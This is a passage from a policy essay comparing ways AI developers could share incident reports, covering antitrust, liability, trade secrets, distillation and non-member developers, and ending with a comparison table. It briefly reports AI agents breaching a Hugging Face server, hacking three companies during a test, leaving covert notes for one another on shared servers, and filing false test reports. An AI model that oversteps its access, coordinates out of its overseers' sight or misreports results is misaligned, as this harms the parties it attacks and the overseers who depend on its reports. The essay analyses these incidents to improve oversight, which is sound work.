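Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a standards body. A standard for what counts as a training episode, a control incident or a grader's access to reasoning would make the companies' figures comparable, which would help every other arrangement here. To pass warnings between companies, the body would also need members to send it incidents and near misses, and staff to study them. A standard written by three companies could build in assumptions that all three share, so outsiders should be able to challenge it.

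Public databases reach the most people. The AI Incident Database includes press coverage of the Hugging Face breach, but not transcripts. Other developers learned more from OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, neither of which came from a compulsory reporting system. Developers could use them because OpenAI chose to publish the report and allow the investigation.

A company may also disclose an incident publicly only after a reporter asks about it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Another developer running similar tests would have had no reason from this incident to check its own logs during that time, unless Google had warned it privately.

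### What stops companies from sharing more

The risk under competition law depends on what companies discuss. A joint decision to delay new models until everybody has fixed a problem is much riskier than a warning about agents that share notes, which reveals nothing about prices. The Frontier Model Forum deals with this risk by limiting what members may share and how they may use it. Companies in the United States can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue a broader statement about sharing information on AI failures, as they did in 2014 when they announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

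Liability is harder to solve. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and what engineers knew, could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Existing computer-crime law is a smaller threat because it requires proof of intentional access. Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their AI agents hack someone.

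The safe harbours that GovAI recommends should have limits, and aviation offers a useful model. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, but courts can still hear the facts its investigators gathered. An AI safe harbour could similarly protect a company's analysis of why its agents broke out while leaving the logs available to the victim. Protection should also lapse if a company reports late or leaves out what it knew.

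Companies can protect trade secrets by sharing less of the record or sharing it with fewer people. SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish if they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The same rule would suit incident reports. Other developers would get a description of the failure and a way to test for it, while an inspector could also read the part about training. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could have told rivals to look for agents leaving notes on shared servers without revealing what it had rewarded its agents for.

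When a report could help attackers, software companies usually tell the affected supplier first and publish once the supplier has had time to fix the flaw. Security teams also label messages to show how widely they may be shared. NIST, NSA and CISA marked their guidance "TLP:CLEAR", which allows unlimited sharing. Stricter labels restrict a message to a community, an organisation or named recipients. A body that received AI reports could send a restricted version at once and publish a safer one later. It would have to set a date for the safer version, or that version might never be published.

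Another reason for developers to guard transcripts is that rivals could train on them. Training a model on a stronger model's output is called distillation, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. An archive of full chains of thought would be excellent training material for distillation. The Frontier Model Forum allows members to use shared information to generate training data, but only to close known safety gaps. That limit is hard to enforce because an example that teaches a model to report test results honestly may also teach it to code better.

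Companies can reduce the risk by sending each other a search program, such as the analyst's program for finding false test reports, instead of transcripts. Copying is also a reason to issue warnings widely, since a model trained on Alder's output might have picked up Alder's fault.

### Developers outside the agreements

Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both voluntary groups, the Frontier Model Forum's exchange and the accord. Amazon and Microsoft are only in the exchange, and Nvidia and xAI are only in the accord. The Forum wants to add other frontier developers and explore sharing with governments. Officials could speed this up by making membership of an exchange a condition of government contracts, though members might share less if they distrusted a company that had joined only to win business.

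No Chinese developer belongs to either group. The EU's AI Act can cover them because it applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. But its duty to report serious incidents covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer Chinese models may well be above the EU's threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it as having systemic risk.

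China also has reporting rules, including the Interim Measures for generative AI that its internet regulator issued in 2023. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) examines how these rules could contribute to emergency preparedness. Under the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. American developers have no regular way to learn from these reports. The American proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents would provide one, but only for threats to national security.

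Publishing lessons openly would reach more developers than any members-only exchange. Alibaba's engineers can read OpenAI's account of the message boards as easily as Google's engineers can, and nobody has to trust them with a secret. But developers can't openly publish reward code or unfixed security holes, and open publication doesn't oblige Chinese companies to share anything in return. A single project confined to the United States and its allies wouldn't oblige them to either.

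### Present arrangements beside a single project

None of these arrangements would have required OpenAI to tell another developer about the message boards in May, and none required it to explain the breach to other developers in July. The main gap is therefore in what the rules cover and where the information goes afterwards, more than in how quickly companies must report. The EU comes closest to getting detailed information, because it can demand records from several rivals, and the Forum comes closest to passing lessons back, but nobody has connected the two.

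If one team in a single project noticed a message board, the project could search every team's logs that day and compare the training behind each case. In Hastings-Woodhouse's version, a board of technical experts would also have legal authority to block the training of a new model or refuse wider permissions for an existing one, a power that California's emergency office lacks. But owning the records would not ensure that the project used them well; OpenAI already owned every record of the May warnings. A project that a government ran only for military, defence or national security purposes might also have to report less to outsiders, because the AI Act, the strongest reporting law that now exists, exempts systems used only for those purposes.

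The table assumes that the single project keeps good records and lets its safety staff open all of them:

| Arrangement | Coverage | Depth of record | Speed | What other developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws (California now; New York and Illinois from 2027) | A few severe kinds of incident | In California, a short description and confidential risk summaries | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; 72 hours in the other two | In California, a yearly summary without names |
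| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents with the most powerful models on the EU market | Causes, failed safeguards and related near misses; the AI Office can demand more | 2 to 15 days under the code | Nothing routinely |
| Federal practices of October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses, including in training | Full logs and root-cause analysis, mostly kept by the developer | No binding deadline | Whatever the developer publishes |
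| White House accord and task force | Six companies for the accord; breaches, hacks and jailbreaks for the reporting process | Not settled | "Immediately", without legal force | No commitment yet |
| Frontier Model Forum's exchange | Six members; weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Whatever members choose to describe | Continuous, with no deadline | Warnings, in confidence, for members only |
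| Standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Shared standards, and incidents only if members send them |
| Public incident databases | Anything that anyone notices and submits | Mostly news reports | Days to months | Everything in the database |
| Hypothetical single project | Every model inside the project, including minor faults | Transcripts, reward code, training data and checkpoints | The same day, if staff notice and search | Teams inside learn at once; outsiders learn what the project releases |
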